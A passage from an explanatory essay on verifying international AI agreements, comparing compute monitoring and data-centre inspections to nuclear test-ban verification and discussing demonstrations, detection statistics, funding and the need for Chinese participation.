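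*Verifying International Agreements on AI* accepts that no threshold can work forever. The aim is to oversee the most advanced models long enough for others to prepare defences before the same abilities spread. A joint commission could lower the threshold without a new treaty, although each reduction would bring in more data centres and raise the cost. Fujimoto and Benz suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which increase openness without setting limits. A notice rule is already close to such a measure.

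### Two lessons from the test ban

Doubts about monitoring can block an agreement even if they later prove exaggerated, as early estimates of the number of unidentifiable Soviet earthquakes did. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to present every imaginable form of evasion as proof that nobody can verify it, much as opponents of the test ban used the theory of explosions in large cavities. The likely equivalent for AI is splitting a training run among many small sites. This is possible, but it takes more coordination than using one site and involves more people who could reveal it. Negotiators would need tests of how well splitting works, and would have to decide how large an undetected run they could tolerate.

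Good monitoring doesn't guarantee an agreement. The superpowers kept testing nuclear weapons for decades after seismologists could have checked a ban. A government that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to warn its rival about its next training run. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, by Cankaya, describes a workshop on AI verification where participants disagreed about how much a working system would change leaders' minds. Such a system would counter the common argument that slowing down is reckless because rivals won't. But governments currently seem to think the benefits of moving fast outweigh the risks, and verification alone may not change that.

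The best reason to build the tools anyway is that a political opening may not last long. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that the 1996 test-ban treaty adopted. Governments alarmed by an AI disaster would probably not wait that long.

### What would show that the tools are ready

A convincing demonstration for the notice rule would take place in a working data centre with real customers. One team, with all the access an owner has, would try to hide scaled-down training runs. Another would try to steal secrets through the inspection equipment. The organisers would publish how many hidden runs the inspectors caught, how quickly, and how many legitimate jobs they flagged. An alarm would count only if it came before the run ended, because a finished model can be copied.

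The inspectors would have to catch 59 hidden runs in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that they miss fewer than one in 20 (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05). This result would apply only to the tricks the first team had thought of. The registry would need a separate test, in which one government hid a few thousand chips and another tried to find them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends small pilots first, then attacks by the best available teams, such as intelligence agencies, and only then mass production. The work is still at or before the first stage. Cankaya's draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit organisation. The engineering company Amodo Design is testing ways to tap data centre cables and to prove that a computer's memory holds nothing hidden. The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, initiated the workshop.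 About 40 people attended, and some of them planned small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts.

Funding is also small. Grants for one leading approach, secure hardware attached to AI chips, totaled $4.1 million in 2024. Funders expected to add $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms in 2025. Around 1960, Berkner's panel asked for $18 million a year for seismology, when a dollar bought far more.

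Workshop participants found almost nobody in mainland China working on treaty verification for AI. A demonstration of AI verification would need Chinese engineers to play the role that Soviet scientists played in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, because Beijing has little reason to trust a system that only Americans have tried to break.
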